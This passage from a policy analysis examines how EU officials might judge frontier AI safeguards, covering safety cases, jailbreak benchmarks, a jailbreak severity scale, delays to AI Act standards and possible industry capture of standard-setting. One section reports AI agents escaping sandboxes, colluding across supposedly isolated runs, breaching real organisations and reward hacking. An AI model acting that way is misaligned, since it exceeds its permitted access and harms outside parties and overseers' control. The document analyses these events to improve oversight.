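The number is much less certain than it looks. If the correct figure is 100 attempts rather than the experts' 20, the added toll is 500. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" and list six assumptions, "some of which are false"; one of the six is that attempts are independent. They recommend choosing cautious values but warn that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms. An earlier paper, *Safety Cases* (2024), also predicted that testers would miss some routes to harm and argued for a margin of safety.

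The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000, whose attempts take more than two weeks. The developer keeps testing after release and has a month to respond when the risk is on course to exceed the threshold. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a new universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was enough. A cyberattack that takes an afternoon would not allow that much time, and the paper does not solve that problem.

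Even so, a safety case is the best of these methods for an official who must decide, because she can dispute each input separately. If Aldermoor's conclusion depends on there being only 20 attempts a year, she can ask where that figure came from.

### Public tests and a scale for jailbreaks

The closest thing to a pass mark is the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026 by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. It defines attacks that a frontier model should withstand. According to FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), its testers drew on more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-guided attacks against each of four models. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as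 biology.

Researchers found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, the search had cost more than $14,200 without success.

Dividing 3 by the 1,000 random attacks gives an upper bound of 0.3% for the two models that withstood them. Such a bound is a poor guide to how a model will fare against a skilled attacker, as the Gemini results show. On Gemini, 18 of the random attacks, or about 2%, were universal jailbreaks, compared with 231 of the 500 expert-guided ones, or 46%. The $14,200 is also about half of what the lone novice in the example safety case might have to spend. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor and does not claim that a model that meets it is secure. If Aldermoor's model failed, the official would have a strong reason to reject the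 filter, since other developers already stop these attacks, but a pass would be a much weaker reason to accept it.

The maintainers of such a test have to keep adding new attacks and still be able to compare results over time. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, lists both aims among the priorities for its jailbreak benchmark. These aims conflict because a model that scores 95% on last year's attacks and 80% on this year's may not have become weaker.

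People also disagree about how bad a successful jailbreak is. In mid-2026 researchers got Anthropic's Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit. Amazon's report of this prompted an American export control directive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, and the model was temporarily unavailable. Anthropic has since said there was "no agreed-upon framework" for describing a jailbreak's severity. Developers can take advantage of this uncertainty. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has often reported jailbreaks himself, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers contest the severity of what researchers report and set their own timetables for repairs.

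The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* offers a common scale. An assessor scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four points: how much ability it unlocks beyond what attackers already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical.

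This scale measures jailbreaks that somebody has already found. Aldermoor can use it to decide which flaw to repair first, but not to estimate how many remain, and version 1.0 covers only cyberattacks. The baseline also shifts as the tools available to everyone improve, so a jailbreak that scores 0 in 2026 may not be comparable with one that scores 0 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and has invited comments until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

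### When the model itself does the harm

Weight security and misuse blocking both assume a human attacker. In several incidents in 2026, the attackers were a developer's own models.

The Hugging Face break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot.

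A developer could have perfect protection against thieves and still have incidents like these. For example, a cap on outgoing data would slow a thief copying Aldermoor's 2-terabyte file, but it would hardly affect an agent that needs to send only a few kilobytes of commands. The complete isolation required at SL5 would also contain agents, but only as a side effect, and no company is known to have reached that level.

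The Hugging Face attack also shows why a clean sandbox record is weak evidence. If 300 test runs pass without an escape, the upper bound on the escape rate is again about 1% per run, and that bound holds only if the runs are independent. Runs are not independent when agents can communicate, because one agent's discovery becomes available to the others.

Public measures of how agents behave are only beginning to appear. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits weaknesses in how a task is scored instead of completing the task. The five models with the lowest rates, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, did this in 0.7% to 9.5% of cases. METR's conclusion about the agents' aim makes these rates relevant to containment, but a model that cheats on a test hasn't necessarily tried to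 leave its sandbox. An official can cite a high rate as a reason to demand stronger containment, but a low rate doesn't prove that the containment works.

### What process standards can still do

The incidents suggest that ISO/IEC 42001 and similar standards have some use for frontier safeguards. Anthropic attributed its breaches to misconfigured evaluations. Two checks that require no agreed failure rate might have helped the company find the mistake well before July: a named employee confirming before every run that the agents had no route to real systems, and an internal auditor checking those confirmations each month.

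Records also make a test repeatable. If Aldermoor notes which versions of the model and filter it tested, what the testers tried and how long they spent, it can repeat the 300 attempts after its next update and add new ones. Without those notes, nobody can tell whether a better result came from a stronger filter or less thorough testing. ISO/IEC makes the modest and accurate claim that an organisation that conforms to the standard can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability. For example, if someone gets past the filter, the official can find out who approved it and what that person knew.

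A checklist covers only the failures its authors thought of, so a capable agent may find a route that isn't on it. The official has only the network diagram for Aldermoor's sandbox so far, and she should ask for both process records and test results. The records should include the name of the person who can stop a run and the configuration check for each recent run. The results should come from a test in which the newest model tries to reach a decoy system outside the sandbox.

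## Checking whether a standard has kept pace with the models

A sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, so the official wants Aldermoor to test its sandbox with the newest model. Standards can go out of date for the same reason. A committee writes for the models it knows, and developers will probably have released several more by the time the Commission cites the finished text. Before relying on a standard, an official should find out when the committee stopped changing it and which clauses depend on what models could do then.

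### From request to citation

The Commission adopted its first request for AI Act standards on 22 May 2023 and asked for them by 30 April 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The request was based on the Commission's proposal for the Act, so JTC 21 spent its first year writing standards for a law that lawmakers were still changing. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission of significant delays. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that by April 2025 CEN and CENELEC expected to finish in 2026.

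Two months later, the European Commission replaced the first request with its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which gave the standards bodies until 31 August, less than ten weeks away. They had already said they would miss that deadline. The Commission kept the same list of standards, aligned their required content with the final Act, and asked for a progress report every three months. (Smith dates the amendment to January 2025, but the decision itself is dated 23 June.)

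The standards bodies missed that deadline too, and in October 2025 their technical boards adopted the exceptional measures described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft could also skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well, and the committee would then save the comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. A test might therefore be published unchanged even after a national body had pointed out that it is easy to cheat.

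The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June, so this standard apparently did not use the shortcut. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and its citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

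The whole process took almost 41 months. Most of that time passed while the committee was working out what the standard should require, and the enquiry didn't open until about 29 months in. Fewer than five months separated the end of the enquiry from the end of the vote, so skipping the vote would have saved five months at most.

### The standards still in progress

According to the European Parliament, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard published under the Act as of 21 October 2026. The records for the other main drafts give little reason to expect a second citation before the end of the year.

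| Draft | Subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry in Finland from May to July 2026 and in Germany from September to November |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Transparency and human oversight | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias and the quality of datasets | In development in July 2026 |
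| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development in July 2026 |

The risk management dates come from the Finnish and German standards bodies, in SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026) and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The drafts in the last three rows are listed in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The data sheet also says JTC 21 has published 18 standards, but that total could mislead as a guide to how much of the Act they cover, since one of them, for example, sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists.

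The cybersecurity draft, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), reached its enquiry about eight months after the due date. The logging draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), was more than 15 months late, and its listed publication date is 30 May 2027. The Commission's request expires before then, on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it again.

### Why the work took so long

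In 2024 the JRC blamed delays on the difficulty of agreeing which standards to write and what each should cover. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* reports that JTC 21's hundreds of experts, from 35 countries, have also argued about working methods and the rules for taking part. In a separate article on the delay, Smith adds that the standards bodies have limited resources and that the EU wants standards in areas "where there is no existing state of the art". Engineers have encrypted files for decades, so a committee can agree fairly quickly on how to do it, but it has much less experience to draw on when specifying human oversight of a system that scores job applicants.

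A committee with hundreds of members may still have few people with the time to write standards. The EU's StandICT programme has given more than 900 experts a total of over €7 million for work on all kinds of digital standards, according to the European Commission. That averages roughly €8,000 each, which would pay for some travel and a few weeks of work, but not for a full-time author.

EU standards have been slow before. Smith notes that the revision of a cement standard has been under way for more than a decade. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead.

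The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products, arrived faster. The Commission requested standards in February 2025 and the first appeared on 18 November 2026, according to its *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That took 21 months, compared with almost 38 from the AI request to the publication of EN 18286. The cybersecurity standard sets out general principles in a field with plenty of established practice. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the novelty of AI caused much of the delay. A standard for blocking biological misuse would be even harder to write, since developers haven't agreed on an acceptable failure rate.

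Several members of the technical committee writing the standards warned that the October 2025 measures to speed up the work could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. CEN-CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry, which would remain open to everyone.

The critics have a reasonable objection to skipping the final vote. A national body can usually accept a draft at the enquiry stage, then reject the final text if the committee ignores its comments. Without a final vote, it has to choose at the enquiry stage between blocking a standard that is already late and accepting one with a known flaw. For logging, accepting the flaw may be right, because a clumsy first edition mostly wastes companies' time. A known flaw in a test of misuse filters would be far worse, because developers could exploit it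 to pass the test and attackers could exploit it to get past the filters.

### Moving the deadline for high-risk systems

Lawmakers responded to the missing standards by giving companies more time. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun.

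Duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI in products such as medical devices and toys start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. These dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension if the standards are late again.

Fixed dates are probably better, because if the duties began only when the standards were ready, companies with employees on the committee could gain from every extra month of drafting. But if the logging standard appears on 30 May 2027 and the Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, recruitment firms will have only about three months to use it before their duties begin.

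The delay can also exempt some systems for much longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment firm could launch its CV-sorting tool in November 2027 and keep it outside the high-risk rules as long as it made no significant changes to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

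Aldermoor can't use the postponement to excuse gaps in its file. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the new dates do not affect them.

### The request the Commission has not made

According to *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the Commission was holding back standards for general-purpose models in November 2025 because it wanted to test the Code of Practice first. Companies might therefore have to wait until at least 2030 for legal certainty. As of 21 October 2026, the Commission had still not requested the standards, according to the European Parliament.

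The estimate of 2030 looks realistic. If the Commission issued a request this month (December 2026) and the work went as fast as it did for EN 18286, the first citation would come in about May 2030. The first standard might again cover quality management, and tests of misuse filters might come later.

There are good reasons to wait before adopting a standard. The AI Office began enforcing the rules only in August 2026, and experience with Model Reports should show which duties cause the most confusion. A premature standard could also entrench a weak test and give every developer that passes it a presumption of conformity. The Commission could make the delay less harmful by publishing what it learns from the reports, so that a future committee can build on it.

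### What happened to the models in the meantime

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how much AI changed while JTC 21 was working. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has a model attempt the same tasks. The model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Taking 16 hours as the figure, the horizon grew by a factor of about 270 in 36 months. That is a little over eight doublings, or one every 4.4 months.

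The measure has important limits. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in many jobs. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how far past that point the best models have gone. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for some recent models by up to 20%, which is very small compared with a factor of 270.

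The time horizon is most relevant to containment, because an agent that can pursue a goal for the equivalent of two working days can try many more ways out of a sandbox than one that loses track of its goal after a few minutes. But the horizon doesn't measure danger. A model that can work 270 times as long is not 270 times as helpful to someone making a biological weapon, and METR's tasks don't test for that kind of help.

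The trend also shows how far a standard can lag behind the models by the time the Commission cites it. If a draft skips the formal vote, its text stops changing when the enquiry opens. At the pace of EN 18286, but without the five months up to the end of the vote, the Commission would cite the standard about seven months after the enquiry opened. If horizons kept doubling every 4.4 months, models would by then manage tasks about three times as long as they could when the text stopped changing.

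### Which clauses would go out of date

Suppose a committee had finished a standard for frontier safeguards in May 2023, and Aldermoor followed it to the letter today.

In a standard written in 2023, the clauses on blocking misuse would be the most out of date. A filter could stop every jailbreak on a list from that year and still fail against one found last month. A pass mark set for 2023 models might also be too low for today's more capable ones.

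Containment clauses would have aged almost as badly. A standard based on the models of early 2023 might have required each agent to run in its own sandbox without covering the case where hundreds of agents find a way to exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A test that gave the agent ten minutes to escape would have seemed generous for a model with a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, but the official would learn very little from it about a model that can work for hours.

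Much of the section on weight security would still be useful, since Aldermoor would still need to encrypt the weights, record where every copy is, and require two people to approve access. The description of the attacker would need more attention, because ten experienced professionals with €1 million can do more in 2026 than in 2023 if a model finds software flaws for them. A defence that once stopped such a team may no longer do so.

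Numerical limits can go out of date even when the idea behind them is sound. Under a cap of one megabyte per second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy Aldermoor's 2-terabyte file of model weights. If engineers learned to compress the weights to a quarter of that size, the thief would need less than six days. A clause requiring copying to take at least 20 days would still work, because Aldermoor would have to lower the cap.

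Requirements to name the person who can stop a training run, report serious incidents and repeat tests after every update would hardly have aged. EN 18286 will probably last well for the same reason, since it also covers how a company organises its work. But the clauses that last longest tend to be the least useful for judging whether a safeguard can withstand an attack. Even when an official sees that Aldermoor follows the latest management standard, they still have to check the date of the attacks in its filter test.

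A standard could avoid part of this problem by requiring testers to use the best attacks known on the day of the test, instead of a fixed list. Auditors would then have to know what those attacks are, and they might disagree. The standard could instead refer to a public collection of attacks that somebody keeps up to date, but then the Commission would be giving legal force to tests that did not exist when it reviewed the text.

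### Would faster standards solve the problem?

The reform that the Commission proposed in October 2026 would cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times. That would help in many industries, but EN 18286, the first AI standard, took less than three and a half years from request to citation, which is already faster than the target if the Commission counts the time in the same way. At the pace of the last few years, models' time horizons would double almost 11 times in four years.

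The proposal also provides for clearer deadlines, but these are unlikely to achieve much alone, because JTC 21 had two clear deadlines and missed both. The proposal's interim outputs are more useful. A committee might agree on how to test a misuse filter long before it agrees on a pass mark, and developers could start using the method and publishing comparable results. However, a company could use an unfinished text to support a claim of conformity, and the committee could later find a serious mistake in that text. An official should therefore record which version the company used and ask what has changed since.

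For frontier models, the most promising part is the wider use of outside technical specifications, under conditions that the law would set. RAND has already published 262 controls for SL3, and FAR.AI has a set of attacks that models should withstand. Recognising an existing document is quicker than asking a committee to write one, and its publisher can revise it without waiting for 35 countries to agree. The Commission would have to check each revision, though, or an outside organisation could change the legal test whenever it liked. Standards bodies other than the three official European ones could also contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised, as it is with frontier safeguards.

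Even if Parliament and the Council adopt the reform, work on standards for frontier models won't start until the Commission asks for it.

The Code of Practice can change faster than a standard. Its drafters took only seven months to rewrite the rules on weight security and drop the numerical targets. As enacted in 2024, Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of codes "as appropriate", but sets no date for them. A fixed schedule would be better, because a busy office can keep putting off a review that has no deadline.

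If horizons kept doubling every 4.4 months, they would grow more than fortyfold between reviews held every two years, but only about two and a half times between reviews held every six months. Reviewing the whole Code twice a year would overburden everyone involved, and most of it doesn't need reviewing that often. The AI Office could leave the rules on responsibility and record-keeping alone for several years and update the guidance on attacks and sandbox tests every six months. It should also update that guidance after certain events, such as a universal jailbreak that works on several companies' models or an agent's escape from a sandbox. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, it could have told developers within weeks to test whether their agents can communicate with each other, without reopening the rest of the Code.

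## Checking who wrote the standard and whose interests it serves

The people who write a standard have to know about new attacks to keep it up to date, and most people with that knowledge work for AI developers or sell them services. An official should find out who wrote a standard before relying on it. The writers' affiliations will rarely justify rejecting the standard, but knowing them can help her decide which clauses to read most carefully.

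### What would count as capture

Capture means bending a rule or standard towards the interests of those it is meant to constrain. To prove it, a critic has to show that a change weakened the text at the public's expense and came from a company the text binds, or from someone acting for such a company.

Suppose a draft standard requires outside testers to attack a misuse filter every three months, but the final text requires tests "at appropriate intervals". If the committee's records show that a developer asked for the change to save money, that is good evidence of capture. But a developer's influence can also improve a standard. The developer might instead have pointed out that its engineers retrain the filter every week, so a quarterly test would miss most versions, and the committee might then have required a test after each retraining.

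Neither the presence of industry experts on a committee nor a company's approval of the finished text is evidence of capture. A committee with no company staff can still produce a captured standard, for example by copying a text that companies wrote elsewhere.

Capture is hardest to detect when nobody proposed a stricter clause, because there is no stricter draft to compare with the final text. The official can still compare the standard with an independent document on the same subject. For example, she could compare a future standard on securing model weights with RAND's list of measures for SL3.

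### How companies can influence a standard

*Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, is the most detailed account of how companies influence European AI standards. It draws on interviews with more than ten people active in AI standard-setting. Several of them spoke anonymously, and Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, so the interviewees' accounts are best treated as untested testimony.

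Taking part takes money and time. Participants usually pay for their own travel, and one from a non-profit said getting access to the documents took nine months. The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, but they can't vote on drafts. According to the European Commission, the trade union body receives an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer body €1.37 million, and both have to spread the money over all kinds of standards, not only AI standards.

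National delegations vote, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Only two of the 89 members of the British committee on AI came from civil society, and 30 of the 52 on the Dutch committee came from industry. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations. A delegation's leader must present the position agreed at home, but can choose how hard to argue for it.

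Consultants don't have to disclose who is paying them. At a JTC 21 meeting, participants hear only a speaker's name and country. Interviewees suspected that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office, but nobody can check this without a register of the consultants' clients.

Whoever writes the first draft also has an advantage, because others have to argue for changes. An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write. Companies can offer their internal policies as a starting text, and a company needs to change little to follow a standard close to its existing policy. Having a small group of already active experts finish the most delayed drafts should save time, but it favours organisations that already had the resources to take part.

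Closed records make it hard to check who shaped a standard and whose interests it serves. CEN and CENELEC don't allow working documents to be shared outside the bodies involved, and under their code of conduct, participants who use what they heard can't reveal who else took part. An outsider can compare the public enquiry draft with the finished standard, but can't see who asked for each change. That makes it difficult for critics to prove capture or for a company that behaved well to show that it did.

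### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory had no official membership list, so it searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to JTC 21. It added people whom others described as members, and a few more from sources such as conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 55% worked for corporations (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

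Nearly a quarter of the corporate members worked for American companies, but more than half worked for European ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, the only Chinese company in the sample, each had four current employees among the members. Companies' interests may also differ by industry, and a maker of medical scanners may want quite different rules from a company that sells cloud computing.

The 55% is uncertain because the list is incomplete. In January 2025, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the search missed 57 of them. The share from corporations and consultancies would then be 39% if none of the 57 worked for either, and 68% if all of them did. There is also an obvious reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, although the group saw none.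 A consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21, while a civil servant gains very little from doing so.

The European Commission has given two different answers on whether industry has a majority on JTC 21. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of participants. In February 2026 it cited a March 2025 questionnaire, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The committee may have changed a little in between, or industry experts may have been less likely to fill in the questionnaire. Corporate Europe Observatory might also have counted some of the "independents" as consultants. The results are on a platform that only members and a few officials can open, and the membership list there gives each expert's national standards body but not their employer. The public record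 therefore does not establish whether industry has a majority.

The count shows that companies had the opportunity to weaken the text, but even a better count would not show whether JTC 21 has been captured. One editor can affect a text more than 20 members who never speak, and a company majority can still write a strict standard.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best-documented attempt to influence JTC 21 involved ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard that Aldermoor's officer offered to add to the file. An expert who worked on both the international and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject.

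Adopting the ISO standard would have weakened protection because it defines risk differently from the AI Act. The Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while the standard covers risks to the organisation. The same expert said the standard's definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit. A recruitment firm, for example, might then have accepted some discrimination in its CV-sorting tool because removing it would cost too much. The European Commission confirmed the mismatch on the record but did not endorse the claim about the companies' role.

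The attempt failed. Other experts objected, and the committee agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The European Commission separately ruled the international standard unsuitable for Article 17, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead.

This episode partly supports both sides. The companies had an advantage because they had helped write the international text that others then had to argue against. The argument delayed the work on quality management by more than a year, but objections from other experts and scrutiny by the Commission prevented the worst result. The companies also had an ordinary commercial reason to want one worldwide standard, so their push for one doesn't prove that they wanted weaker protection. Some interviewees suspected them of delaying the work on purpose, but the only evidence they offered was the delay itself.

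### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, so the complaint was about the Commission. The group alleged that the Commission had failed to make the standards bodies publish who sits on JTC 21 and whose interests they represent, had left minutes and working documents closed, and had allowed big technology companies to dominate. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, including a requirement that consultants name their clients.

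Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions and a list of documents she wanted to inspect. She was particularly interested in the Commission's earlier statement that it was "not responsible for the content" of standards or how the standards bodies produce them. She found this hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's rulings on harmonised standards.

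In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process closely and check the final drafts. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and a year earlier about a dozen had reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each covered. The Commission had often used outside consultants to assess standards, including Ernst & Young, which also has staff on JTC 21. For the AI standards it will use its own experts, which removes one conflict of interest.

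The Commission refused to release the drafting records. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the public's right to read the law doesn't cover drafts and minutes. It also argued that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Anyone who wants to see the documents can ask to join through a national body, which is a reasonable suggestion for a company but not much help to a rejected job applicant.

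The Commission also rejected applying the rules for expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and this requirement would exclude every company that makes AI systems from JTC 21. That is a good argument against copying the rule in full, but a committee could keep its industry experts and still publish their employers and, for consultants, their clients. On such disclosure, the Commission said only that the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model would have to be assessed. Those bodies earn money by selling finished standards, and it is hard to see how a list of employers would reduce sales.

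Anjinho wrote again in April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She credited the Commission with clarifying how it monitors the work, but considered access to agendas, minutes and membership lists unresolved. The Court had ruled on finished standards and had not decided whether the public interest could also require disclosure of drafting records. She asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission has to demand more openness.

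On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman announced the outcome of the inquiry under the title "Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI". The Ombudsman can't issue binding orders, so the Commission doesn't have to comply, and EN 18286 keeps its presumption of conformity. The Ombudsman examined how the Commission oversees the process, and none of the 13 questions was about whether companies had weakened a particular clause, so it would be wrong to cite the case as a finding of capture.

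More openness could still matter a great deal for the next standard. The Commission's October 2026 reform proposal also aims to increase transparency and make certain standards free to read, according to The Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). Free access to finished standards would help people follow them, but anyone investigating capture needs the comments on each draft, with the name and employer of each commenter.

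### Lobbying over the Code of Practice

The Code matters more to Aldermoor than anything JTC 21 has written, and its drafting was more open in one respect, because the public could read several drafts. The Commission's call for views drew 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory, developers of general-purpose models also got workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting groups, which other participants could not attend.

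The workshops gave developers better access, but they also had a practical purpose, because a drafter who wants to know how long a filter test takes has to ask someone who runs such tests. The group predicted that developers would do most of the work. However, the chairs responsible for the drafts included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former MEP Marietje Schaake and various academics. Campaigners were also concerned about the consultancies that the Commission hired to support the drafting. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory planned another complaint to the Ombudsman, alleging that the consultancies had conflicts of interest.

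The drafts are better evidence of whose interests the standard serves than the lists of participants. The drafters tightened the rules on security measures, but they gave developers more freedom by dropping the numerical targets, the SL3 minimum and the independent assessment of risk. Dropping the targets and the SL3 label changed little in substance, so neither change is strong evidence of capture. Dropping the independent assessment is more troubling, because nobody outside the company now has to judge a developer's conclusion that a risk is acceptable. The drafters may have dropped it because too few outsiders were qualified to make that judgement. The drafts don't show who asked for the changes, so the second half of the test for capture remains unmet.

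When Meta refused to sign the Code, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code included measures far beyond the scope of the AI Act. This suggests that the Code requires something at least one developer would rather not do. But a rule can be stricter than a company wants and still too weak to stop a biological attack, so Meta's objection doesn't show that the drafters found the right balance.

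### Who wrote the benchmarks

RAND doesn't develop frontier models, but some of the people who helped it write the security levels have business in the field. The chief executive of Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) co-wrote the 2024 report. Irregular tests models for AI developers, and its evaluations featured in the security assessments of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Nearly half of the experts RAND interviewed worked at frontier AI companies.

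Someone with this background could in principle be biased in two ways. A firm that depends on developers might prefer levels that its clients can reach, and a firm that sells security tests might prefer levels that require many of them. The clauses to check are therefore those that set the difficulty of the levels and the amount of outside testing.

The levels are not easy to reach, since even OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly reach SL3 at best. If the developers had captured the benchmark, they would presumably score better on it. The benchmark's outside reviews and attack tests create work for security firms, but an official would want them regardless of who proposed them, because a company that only tests itself may miss its own mistakes. Nothing in the levels points to capture, but a careful reader should still know about the co-author's job and that developers' staff contributed to the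 draft SL5 standard.

If the firm Aldermoor hires to certify that it has reached SL3 also helped write the benchmark, the firm would be interpreting its own text for a paying client. The official should ask for the full test report, including what the testers tried and where they stopped, or ask for a second firm.

The Frontier Model Forum's rating scale for jailbreaks needs scrutiny because developers founded the forum and the scale rates failures of their own products. A jailbreak scores lower if attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. This is sensible because such a jailbreak adds little danger, but a developer could play down a failure by pointing to a rival's poorly protected model. An assessor who doesn't work for the developer should therefore decide what help attackers could already get.

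### The defence of industry's role

Most of the people who know how misuse filters fail work at companies that run them, and a committee without these people might write a test that measures nothing useful. The European Commission similarly argues that standards need people with highly technical backgrounds and that companies will be their main users. This is a strong argument for consulting industry, but it doesn't follow that industry should also draft the standards or vote on them, just as courts hear expert witnesses without letting them write the judgment.

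Consensus rules offer some protection against a single company, as the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 showed, but much less when all the companies want the same thing. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants preferred standards about best practice to enforceable requirements. If most of a committee shares that preference, consensus will tend to produce weaker requirements even if everyone follows the rules. A committee on frontier safeguards would be especially vulnerable to this, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and they would all have to meet whatever pass mark it set.

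The Commission's review before citation is the best of the safeguards. It sensibly requires that the text fit the law, leave no room for arbitrary choices, and describe tests that others can repeat. It can catch a wrong definition of risk, because the Act contains the right one. It is much less likely to catch too low a pass mark, because the law requires an "acceptable" level of risk without giving a figure to compare the committee's with. The Commission also says it can't interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements, and a committee could easily present a pass mark as technical content.

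Public-interest groups sit on the committee too, and some have influential roles. The trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the body for small firms chairs the working group on risk and quality management. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that such groups should be able to shape standards and not merely be present. The distinction is fair, because a consumer expert who attends every meeting without a vote may improve many clauses but can't stop the committee from adopting a bad one.

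### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

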